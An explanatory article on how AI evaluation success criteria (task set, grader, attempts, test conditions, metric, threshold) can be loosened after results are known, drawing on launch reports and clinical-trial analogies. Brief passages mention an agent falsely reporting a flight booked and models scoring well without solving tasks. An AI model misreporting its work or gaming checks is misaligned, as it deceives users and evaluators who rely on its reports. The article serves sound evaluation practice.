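# Loosening success criteria after the results are known, and independent checks of evaluation results

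## What an evaluation counts as success

To evaluate an AI system, people give it a set of tasks, score its output, and decide from the scores whether it is good enough, or safe enough, for some purpose. That decision depends on both the system and a rule for what counts as success, which people write and can change after they have seen the scores.

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that repairs faulty computer programs. Before the test, the company and a customer agree that the model must repair 80 of 100 programs. It repairs 72. The company then lowers the threshold to 70 in its report and reports a pass, although the model and its answers have not changed since the test.

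### The six parts of a success criterion

The success criterion is the full rule that turns a system's outputs into a verdict. The bar of 80 is its most visible part. The result of 72 depends on five other choices, and changing any of them could have changed the result.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks count | 100 faulty programs |
| Grader | Who or what marks each output right or wrong: a program, a person or an AI model | The automated tests that come with each program |
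| Attempts | How many tries the model gets at each task | One |
| Test conditions | The tools, instructions and limits the model works under | A code editor, one hour per program, no internet |
| Metric | How the marks combine into one score | Share of programs repaired |
| Threshold | The score at which the verdict changes | 80% |

The meaning of "success criteria" varies slightly between sources. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term for the criteria of a single task and calls each attempt at the task a "trial". Judging a whole system requires the broader rule in the table.

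How strict a test is depends largely on the grader. A fix to a faulty program can be checked with tests that either pass or fail. A customer-service conversation has no such tests, so evaluators have it marked by people or by a second AI model with a written marking guide (a rubric). A single task can also have several graders. Anthropic describes setups that require every grader to pass, setups that require a weighted total to reach a cutoff, and mixtures of the two. Under different rules, two evaluators with the same outputs and the same individual marks could count different numbers of solved tasks.

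Test conditions include the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and limits. A test of an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools, measures the model and the scaffold together. In the example, the same model might have scored 80 or 60 with a different scaffold, rather than 72.

An evaluation's result depends on both the number of attempts and how they are counted. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. A common metric is pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A stricter one, pass^k, is the share that it solves on all k attempts. A model with a 75% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would score about 42% on pass^3 (0.75³) and about 98% on pass@3 (1 − 0.25³). If the threshold for success is 80%, the same model narrowly fails with one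 attempt per task, fails by a wide margin on pass^3, and passes easily on pass@3.

### Scores and verdicts

A score is a measurement, such as 72 out of 100, and a verdict is a decision based on that score, such as that the model passed or is safe to release. The first five rows of the table determine the score, and the threshold turns it into a verdict.

Technical guidance often explains how to score a model but not what score counts as success. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice agreed among nine countries and the European Union. It defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, including how evaluators choose items, format prompts, query the model and score its outputs. The document does not cover how to interpret results,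 so an evaluator can follow it and still need someone to set a threshold before reaching a verdict.

*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work for users, shows how much the choice of cutoff can matter. A run passes if it earns at least 85% of the marks and no component of the rubric scores below 3, and 31.72% of all runs pass. With the cutoff at 75%, 53.86% of the same runs pass, and at 95% only 7.38% do. The ranking of the systems changes much less. For cutoffs between 75% and 90%, the ranking by pass rate has a correlation of at least 0.94 with the ranking at 85%. The same two models tie for the highest pass rate at 85%, and one of them has the highest at every other cutoff. So a claim that one system beats another may well still hold after the cutoff is moved, even when a claim that a system is good enough does not. *EverydayBench* reports the pass rates for all the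 cutoffs together, so readers who prefer a different one can look up the result.

### Which direction counts as looser

In the software example, the company claims that the model can do something (a capability claim), so loosening the success criteria means lowering the bar to make it easier to reach.

For safety claims, by contrast, success usually means a low score. Suppose the same company promises to release a new model only if it solves fewer than 20 of 100 tasks that involve breaking into computer networks. This is a rule-out test, in which evaluators take a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The model solves 26. If the company then raises the limit to 30, it loosens the rule, because the model now passes.

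The reversal applies to the other parts of the criterion too. A harsh grader, a single attempt, a short time limit and a poorly built scaffold all lower a model's score, which hurts the company in a capability test but helps it in a rule-out test, where the model passes by scoring low on a dangerous capability. The International Network warns that evaluators who do too little to draw out a model's abilities can miss capabilities it doesn't display under default settings.

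A standard can include both a minimum and a maximum. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and on what conditions. Epstein suggests that regulators could require a minimum accuracy and a maximum rate of confident errors, meaning wrong answers from a model that could have said it did not know. That standard could be loosened by lowering the minimum or raising the maximum.

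Epstein's own threshold is a less obvious case. The plan of 10 July 2026, written before any model ran, was to test whether the leading model passes or fails on Australian clinical policy. The result would depend on the 95% confidence interval around that model's accuracy, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the observed score. An interval wholly below 90% would mean that models fail, one wholly above 90% would mean that they pass, and one that included 90% would be inconclusive. On 7 September, when the results were available, Epstein raised the threshold to 95%.

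Epstein disclosed that the higher threshold made a "models fail" verdict easier to reach, and that this verdict would continue the project. The stated reason for raising the threshold was clinical: one error in ten is too many where a rule decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. Whether a change loosens a criterion depends on which verdict the person making it wants, so a higher threshold is not necessarily stricter.

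### Post-hoc relaxation, and changes that resemble it

Post-hoc relaxation means changing the success criterion after the results are visible, making the wanted verdict easier to reach, and reporting the new verdict without the original beside it. The company with the repair model did all three.

If the company and its customer had agreed on 70 before the test, the customer might have bought a mediocre model, but 72 would have been a real pass. If the company had written that the model missed the agreed 80 and would have passed at 70, the customer could have judged the case for 70 on its merits. Epstein's change came after the results and favoured a verdict in which the author had an interest, but the paper discloses the old threshold, the new one, the date and the reason. It also gives the outcome under both thresholds, so a reader who distrusts the new one can use the old. The best model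 scored 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes both 90% and 95%, so the verdict is undecided under either threshold.

In the definition, "after the results are visible" refers to results on the tasks that decide the verdict. Making adjustments on practice tasks is an ordinary part of building a good test, which requires looking at outputs. The International Network accepts that evaluators may have to refine prompts and rubrics in light of early outputs. It asks them to do this on separate data from that used for the final results, and to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

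*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which describes building an AI agent for business data, gives an example of a criterion that was not loosened. The team planned to train its model further, but only under three conditions that it set before any data existed. The test setup had to be stable, the comparison runs had to be complete, and the team had to have at least 100 verified training examples of recurring errors that better prompts or better information retrieval did not solve. The project met the first two conditions but had too few examples. The team could easily have argued that somewhat fewer were enough, but it did not go ahead with the training, and it published the evidence so that others could check the decision.

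A correction also comes after the results and can change a verdict, but it repairs a demonstrable fault in the test, and the evaluator applies it to every system, whichever way the scores move. Epstein also made a correction. A question about acute rheumatic fever asked how long a patient needs preventive treatment. The answer key, written from a 2017 review, gave ten years or until age 21, but since 2020 the Australian guideline has set a minimum of five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Of the 28 models, 19 had given the current answer and been marked wrong, and eight had given the old answer and been marked right. Epstein replaced the key and marked the stored answers of all 28 models again. The eight lost credit for the question, and 18 of the 19 gained it. The other had given the right figure but had also declined to answer.

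This correction is convincing because a published guideline proves the fault, and anyone can consult it without knowing the scores. The correction also went against the author's disclosed interest, since it gave the leading model one more correct answer and moved it further from a "models fail" verdict. Most disputed corrections are harder to judge.

### Why it needs no dishonesty

The company in the example may sincerely believe that 70 was the right threshold all along. Every test has flaws, and people look for them after a failure.

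Evaluators who review failed results will sometimes have a fair argument for counting one as a success. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a customer service benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the task as written but found a better solution for the user.

Suppose the company's staff reread the 28 failed repairs and find eight such cases. The score becomes 80 and the model passes. Each of the eight decisions might be defensible, but the new score is still biased because nobody reread the 72 successes, which can also contain errors. For example, an agent may report that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that checks only the agent's message will count this as a success. The International Network advises evaluators to read the records of failed runs in particular, and separately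 to scan for models that score well without solving the task. An evaluator who follows only the first recommendation will correct only the errors that lowered the score.

Psychologists study this pattern as motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate use the methods of reasoning they consider most appropriate, while people who want to arrive at a particular conclusion use those they consider most likely to yield it. Someone who chooses a pass mark after seeing the score can easily reason toward the result they want, and may not notice doing so.

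*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010) describes an experiment by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues. They prepared two versions of a report of a medical trial that differed only in the main finding, one positive and one showing no difference between treatments. Each of 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals assessed one version. Those who read the no-difference version found an average of 0.85 errors, against 0.41 for those who read the positive one. They also gave lower marks to the methods, although the methods sections were identical. The reviewers were not setting a pass mark, so the experiment bears on evaluations only by analogy. But they presumably had little to gain from either finding, whereas an evaluator whose own model has just missed the pass mark has a good deal to gain from a pass.

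### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Clinical researchers have for years used the term "outcome switching" for a closely related problem, a discrepancy between the outcomes they specified for a trial and those they later report. An outcome is what a trial measures to judge a treatment, such as survival after five years. The primary outcome is the main one, and researchers are supposed to enter it in a public registry in advance. The literature review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* lists the forms of outcome switching: researchers drop a registered primary outcome, add an unregistered one, demote a primary outcome to secondary, promote a secondary one to primary, or change when they measure. Most of these change the metric, one of the six parts.

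The practice is common. The same review cites a survey of 27 studies with a median discrepancy rate of 31%. The rate was higher in trials of COVID-19 treatments and other interventions. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports that 104 of 212 trials had switched primary outcomes. In 39, the primary outcome was completely different. In 21, the researchers kept the same variable and changed only its time frame or how they expressed it, which readers would be unlikely to notice without the registry entry. Sixteen of the 104 reports justified the switch.

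Outcome switching is broader than post-hoc relaxation, because researchers can switch before they have seen any data, and the switch need not help them. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found switched primary outcomes in 23 of 101 trials. The direction of the change could be judged in 16 of these, and it favoured a statistically significant result in six. None of the 23 articles mentioned the change, so it could be found only by comparing them with the registry.

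## Which parts of a success criterion can be loosened

Readers who suspect outcome switching in a clinical trial can compare the article with the registry entry. AI companies seldom register a benchmark test in advance, so readers of a launch announcement usually have only its footnotes. Companies often use these to disclose a choice about one of the six parts, and sometimes to explain it, but they hardly ever say when they made it. The footnotes can show how much a choice affects a score, but without dates they do not prove that anyone relaxed a criterion after seeing a bad result.

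### Task set

A company can raise a score by leaving out tasks that its system fails. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix a bug in real software. OpenAI left out 23 of the problems, so the score is the percentage of the remaining 477 that the model solved.

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems, and GPT-5 solved about 357 of the remaining 477 (0.749 × 477). Its score on the full set would have been 71.4% (357/500) if it had failed all 23 omitted problems, and 76.0% (380/500) if it had solved them all. The difference of 4.6 points equals the share of problems omitted.

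Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported a score of 74.5% for a rival model on all 500 problems. GPT-5's lead was 0.4 points, much less than the uncertainty from leaving out 23 problems. To stay ahead on the full set, it would have needed to solve at least 16 of them. That is a slightly lower rate than it achieved on the rest, so it may well have led, but the two published scores aren't enough to tell.

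OpenAI wrote in a chart caption that solutions to the 23 problems it left out did not reliably pass on its infrastructure, and in a footnote that the problems could not run there. Either would be a fair reason to leave them out, since a correct answer could fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic's count shows that another company could run all 500 problems, but OpenAI did list the 23 by name, so others can test them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, OpenAI had also used 477 problems for its earlier models o3 and o4-mini, so it is unlikely to have picked the 23 because GPT-5 had failed them.

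Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for similar reasons, and it checked how much this changes scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the smaller model GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the benchmark developers' leaderboard and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every other problem and none of the 16. Epoch AI thinks a difference that large is unlikely, because models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. This is decent evidence that leaving out tasks for technical reasons does little harm, though it comes from a different list of problems and a different model.

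Deciding which tasks count is harder when a model refuses some of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable models refuse some requests that touch on biology or hacking, and an evaluator can pass those requests to an older Claude model, called a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers of Claude Fable 5 had to choose between a "pure" evaluation of the model alone and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks.

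*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent testing company Vals AI, reports how much fallbacks changed the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The score was 85.02% with fallbacks allowed and 79.03% when Vals AI counted the 23 fallback-assisted tasks out of 267 as failures. These figures imply that the fallback models solved 16 of the 23. Dropping the 23 tasks altogether would give Fable 5.1 a score of 211 out of 244, or 86.5%, which Vals AI did not report.

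Dropping the tasks is the most flattering of the three options, and it occurs in practice. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it pointed out that the leaderboard results of its rival Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in mentioning this. A buyer who wants to know what the product will do should probably count a refusal as a failure, while a researcher who wants to know what the model can do might reasonably drop it.

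### Grader

A more lenient grader raises scores without any change in the answers. On its GPT-5 page, OpenAI also reported 69.6% on MultiChallenge, a test of whether a model makes proper use of earlier messages in a conversation. The default grader is an AI model, GPT-4o. OpenAI replaced it with o3-mini, another of its own models, because it found that GPT-4o frequently mis-scored answers and that o3-mini was significantly more accurate on the samples it inspected. OpenAI used the new grader for all eight of its models in the table, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with a rival's score under the default grader.

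OpenAI may well be right about GPT-4o, but a reader can't tell from "more accurate" which way the score moved, or how far. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A harsh grader that rejects 15% of the good answers and accepts 5% of the bad ones would pass 53 answers (51 good and 2 bad). A lenient grader that rejects 5% of the good answers and accepts 15% of the bad ones would pass 63 (57 good and 6 bad). The lenient grader is slightly more accurate, with 9 wrong marks against 11, but switching to it raises the score by ten points, to three points above the correct score of 60.

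To check a change like OpenAI's, readers would need every model's score under both graders. They would also need a sample of answers marked by people who did not know which model wrote each answer or how either grader had marked it, with separate counts of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers. OpenAI's page gives scores under the new grader only, and does not give sample sizes or error rates.

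Anthropic disclosed more when it changed its marking of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanied the model, opens with a dated list of changes. In March 2026, a month after the launch, an improved check for cheating flagged three more answers from the model's best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The change was easy to publish because it was tiny and lowered the model's score. Still, the list gives the old score, the new score, the date and the reason, which is what a reader needs.

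### Attempts

More attempts per task make it easier to succeed at least once, and the gain can be very large. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it succeeds at least once is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

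A model that fails nine times out of ten has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, a 65% chance in ten, and about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) in thirty.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model has the same knowledge and the same gaps each time. A model that has failed a task once is therefore more likely than average to fail it again. In the extreme case, a model with a score of 10% always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, so its pass@30 is also 10%. When the formula is applied to a model's average score, the result is an upper bound rather than a prediction.

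On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, one model scored far below the ceiling. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four, where the formula would predict 96%. Readers therefore can't work out a model's pass@1 from its pass@4 alone, so the company has to publish both, as OpenAI did here.

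In one sentence, Anthropic's summary of the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.6 reports about 100% on the benchmark Cybench at pass@30 (at least one success in thirty attempts) and 66% on the benchmark CyberGym at pass@1 (a single attempt). Both scores are labelled, but a reader who skips the labels might conclude that the model had mastered the Cybench tasks and was only fairly good at the CyberGym ones. A model that fails most of its attempts could still score close to 100% if it gets thirty attempts at each task. The looser rule suited Anthropic's purpose, which was to find out how dangerous the model might be, because an attacker who can try thirty times needs to succeed only once. Using pass@1 for Cybench could have made the model look safer.

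A company can also benefit from extra attempts without changing k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzes 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models and two scaffolds. The pass@1 score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. A company that runs the whole test several times and publishes the best run can therefore gain a few points and still truthfully label the result pass@1. Anthropic avoided this on SWE-bench Verified by averaging Opus 4.6's results over 25 runs.

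### Test conditions

Limits on time, memory and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) matter most for agents, which install software, run programs and try again when something fails.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports how memory and processor limits affected one Claude model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company ran the model under six settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended resources to no limit, and kept everything else the same. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

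Most of the gain came above three times the recommended resources. Between strict enforcement and that level, the share of attempts that crashed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change measurably, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, crashes fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4 points. The model could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Extra memory therefore fixed technical faults in the test up to that level and made the test easier beyond it, and only measurement could show where the change occurred. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the test conditions are known to match.

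The scaffold can matter more than the hardware. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic measured 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex with a common scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Its own Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with the common scaffold. Anthropic could have reported a lead of 7.9 points under matched conditions, but its summary table used the higher score for GPT-5.2-Codex, which reduced the lead to 0.7 points.

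Instructions have a smaller effect, at least in this case. Anthropic reported a main SWE-bench Verified score of 80.84% for Opus 4.6, and separately reported 81.4% with a prompt urging the model to use its tools more and write its own tests. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed thorough checking and published only the score with that prompt. It said the same prompt had not helped o3.

When a tester improves the conditions for all models, old and new scores stop being comparable. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Someone comparing a January score with a March one might have mistaken the difference for progress in AI. To guard against this, Epoch AI gave the test a new version number, retested the most important models, and showed only the new results in its default chart.

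The maintainers of Terminal-Bench use version numbers to show how much of an evaluation must be repeated after a change. If the first digit changes, everyone must run the test again. If the second changes, saved outputs only need to be re-scored, and if the third changes, old results remain valid. For version 4.0, the maintainers gave every task an eight-hour time limit, reset the memory and processor limits using Anthropic's method, removed eight tasks and repaired nineteen.

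OpenAI changed the conditions of a test after a poor result and published the order of events. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes employees' surprise at GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. They examined the model's attempts and found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. They then kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

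OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use the model in its products. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses the same plain scaffold for every company because that makes models easier to compare. OpenAI changed the rule after seeing the results, and the change favoured its model, but it was not a post-hoc relaxation because OpenAI published both scores and explained the difference.

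### Metric and threshold

Partial credit can greatly raise a score. If every task in a test has four steps and a model completes three steps of each, it scores 75% with partial credit and 0% without.

The evaluator must also choose whether to report the average or the maximum of several scores. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported the higher of the scores with and without extended reasoning on each benchmark, and noted which one it had used. For Opus 4.6, it averaged most capability scores over five runs. When it tested whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, it usually reported the maximum of 30 runs, which is the stricter choice because a high score on those tests is a warning.

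Quoting only the best part of a test in a summary has a similar effect to leaving out the rest. τ²-bench is a customer service test in three parts, and OpenAI put GPT-5's telecom score of 96.7% in the opening paragraphs of its announcement. The model scored 81.1% on the retail part and 62.6% on the airline part, where the rules contain loopholes and o3 scored slightly higher. GPT-5 was still better overall, with a plain average of 80.1% against 67.7% for o3, but that gap is much smaller than the one on telecom, where o3 scored 58.2%. OpenAI had a reason to single out telecom, because that part was only two months old and no model had scored above 49% when it was released. The announcement gives all three scores in a table further down the page.

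A small change to the threshold can change the result when the score is close to it. One of Anthropic's safety tests for Opus 4.6 has 45 hard programming problems, and the model crosses the threshold if it solves more than half on average. It averaged 21.24, just under the required 22.5. It would have crossed a threshold of 45% instead of 50%. Counting the best run instead of the average would also have put it over the original threshold if any run had solved at least 23 problems.

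### The choices in one launch

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 involved most of these choices. OpenAI notes under its tables that the scores are the maximum at any effort, meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, it gave partial credit and used only a subset of tasks that work without the internet. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, it lifted the six-hour time limit for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to assess their full abilities, but said this made little difference because both models are fast.

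On another hacking test, OpenAI kept a 300-turn cap that held back Sol, the older model. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which would make Astra's score about three times as high.

The most widely quoted comparison used a different scaffold for each model. OpenAI's table gives 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% for Sol. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% with the standard one. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold. A footnote states that Astra used OpenAI's settings, but many people repeated the numbers without it. The technology news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol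 under the standard scaffold, which supports the claim of a great advance, but the claim that it had nearly completed the benchmark depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

Other companies' tables from the same week differed in the same ways. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that Claude Opus 5 was listed at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI listed 70.2% for the offline subset. Marie sees nothing wrong with copying a rival's published score, but he is concerned that a company may test its new model with the latest scaffold and the highest effort setting, then compare it with older or less carefully tuned results for its competitors.

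The Internet Archive saved successive versions of the Astra launch page, which also give some evidence of when changes were made. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared them. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and was back at 4.2% by the next day. Claude Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then partly recovered. Some changes helped competitors, including two Claude models that gained between one and two points on a health benchmark. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's result for the maximum effort setting. The published figure was 99.9%, ARC Prize's result for a lower setting.

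OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told her that such late changes are common and that companies should report what they changed about the assessment. The changes went in both directions, and some were reversed within a day, which looks more like haste than a plan to relax the criteria. But a reader who saw only the final page would not have known about the changes.

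### Disclosures that expose a change

Companies could make most of these changes visible by publishing a few more figures.

| Part | Looser for a capability claim | Looser for a rule-out test | Disclosure that exposes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Leave out tasks the system fails | Leave out tasks the system solves | A list of the omitted tasks, and the score if all of them count as failures or as successes |
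| Grader | More lenient | Harsher | Every system's score under both graders, and a sample marked by people |
| Attempts | More attempts, or the best of several runs | Fewer attempts | The value of k, the number of runs, and the average score for a single attempt |
| Test conditions | More time, memory and tokens; a better scaffold | Tighter limits; a weaker scaffold | The settings for every system, and the score under the benchmark's default settings |
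| Metric | Partial credit, the best part of the test, or the maximum | Full credit only, the weakest part, or the average | Scores on every part, with and without partial credit, and the average and spread of the runs |
| Threshold | Lower | Higher | The original threshold and the date on which someone set it |

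## How choosing the criterion late produces false passes

Launch announcements show that changing one part of a criterion can move a score by several points. A false pass is a pass by a system whose true ability is below the agreed threshold. Even an honest test with a fixed threshold produces some false passes, because a weak system sometimes scores well by chance, but choosing the criterion after the results are known produces more.

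In the extreme case, the company with the program-repair model can set its threshold at whatever score the model gets. Whether the model repairs 31 programs or 72, that number becomes the threshold. Every model passes, so a customer who hears that this one passed learns nothing about it.

A likelihood ratio makes "learns nothing" precise. It is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to measure the evidence in AI safety tests. If good and bad models are both certain to pass, the ratio is 1, and a pass gives the customer no evidence about whether the model is good or bad.

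### Moving the threshold

Most companies would lower a threshold only so far. Suppose a model can repair 70% of programs of a certain kind. It takes a test of 100 such programs, and its chance of success on each is independent of the others. The probability of exactly x successes in n tasks, with a true success rate of p, is given by the binomial formula:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

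Here C(n, x) = n!/(x!(n − x)!) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n tasks succeed. The chance of a pass is the sum of these probabilities for every x from the threshold to n. The table compares this model with one whose true rate is 80%.

| Threshold | Chance that the 70% model passes | Chance that the 80% model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.6% | 56% | 34 |
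| 75 | 16% | 91% | 5.6 |
| 70 | 55% | 99% | 1.8 |
| Whatever the model scores | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 75 makes a false pass ten times as likely, even if the company didn't plan to lower it. If the company would keep the threshold at 80 for a model that reached it and lower it to 75 for one that didn't, then its real threshold was 75 from the start, because any score of 75 or more would pass.

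A company might reasonably choose a threshold of 75 to avoid rejecting good models too often, since the 80% model fails a threshold of 80 in 44% of tests. The harm comes when customers believe the threshold was 80 and so take a pass as much stronger evidence than it is.

The same arithmetic applies to rule-out tests. Suppose the model that had to solve fewer than 20 of 100 hacking tasks has a true success rate of 25%. It has a 10% chance of passing. If the company raises the limit to 30, that chance rises to 85%.

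All these figures assume independent tasks. If a test contains groups of similar tasks that a model tends to solve or fail together, scores vary more and lucky passes are more common.

### Choosing among several criteria

A company can also keep its threshold and try several criteria, such as different graders or subsets of tasks, then report one that the model passes. Suppose that a weak model has a probability α of passing each of m criteria. If the criteria are independent, the pass@k formula applies, with criteria in place of attempts:

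P(at least one false pass) = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

If α is 5%, the chance of a false pass is 23% with five criteria and 64% with twenty.

Criteria applied to the same answers are rarely independent. Two graders who mark the same 100 answers will agree on most of them, so a model that passes by luck with one will often pass with the other. The second grader therefore adds few new chances to pass, and none if the two always agree. However the criteria are related, the chance of a false pass is at most mα, the sum of the separate probabilities. The sum is an upper limit because it counts a run more than once if the run passes under several criteria. For five criteria at 5%, the limit is 25%, only slightly above the figure for independent criteria.

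### Simulations of flexible analysis

Psychologists know this problem from significance testing. A P-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if P is below 0.05. A researcher who fixes one analysis in advance therefore gets a false positive, the equivalent of a false pass, in 5% of studies where no effect exists.

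Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated researchers who leave some choices open. They generated 15,000 random samples, typically with two groups of 20 observations each and no real difference between the groups, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a significant result.

| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
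| A. Which of two related measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| C. Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| D. Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

In the row for related measures, correlation between the tests lowers the false-positive rate. The three tests would give a rate of 14.3% if they were independent. The rate is 9.5% because the two measures have a correlation of 0.5 and the third test uses their average.

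The 60.7% figure is for a researcher who uses all four freedoms and reports any success, so it does not measure the share of published findings that are false. It isn't an upper limit either, because the simulation left out other common choices, such as which participants to exclude.

The same researchers also ran a real experiment to support an impossible claim, that students were almost a year and a half younger after hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after hearing a control song (P = 0.040). Every statement in their report was true, but the report left out a third song, the students who had heard it, and the fact that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. They had also collected about a dozen measures and picked one, the age of each student's father, to adjust the comparison. Without that adjustment, P was 0.33.

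### Cutpoints chosen from the data

Cancer researchers have studied a problem even closer to a moved threshold. They often use a cutpoint to divide patients into groups with high and low values of a tumour marker, then compare the groups' survival. Some try every observed value as the cutpoint and report the one with the smallest P-value, which they call "optimal".

Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) examined this method in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Altman (1998) summarises the results in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*. The false-positive rate is around 40% instead of 5%, and a reported P-value of 0.002 corresponds to a true value of about 0.05. Eighty independent tests would produce at least one false positive 98% of the time. The rate is lower here because moving a cutpoint past a single patient barely changes the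 two groups, which makes the tests correlated.

Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, demonstrated the problem with data from 109 breast cancer patients. The marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. The researchers shuffled its values among the patients, which destroyed any real link with survival, and then searched for the best cutpoint. They did this 100 times and got 44 significant results. When they corrected for the search, 5 remained, as expected from a 5% error rate. In the real, unshuffled data, patients above the best cutpoint appeared to have 2.4 times the risk of those below it (P = 0.007), but the corrected P-value was 0.123.

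Searching for the best cutpoint can still make a weak or absent effect look strong. Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026), in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, suspected that such a search might explain a claim linking a gene to survival in brain cancer. They searched for the best cutpoint and found an 83% higher death rate in one group (P = 0.004), but this result did not hold up after correction. When they analysed the gene's activity without a cutpoint, they found no consistent link with survival across three sets of patients.

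### Keeping the error rate down

The simplest protection is to fix one criterion before the results exist. Altman (1991) pointed out in *Categorising continuous variables* that the important property of a cutpoint such as the median is that researchers can specify it without examining the data. Evaluators who want more freedom can use other methods to control the number of false passes.

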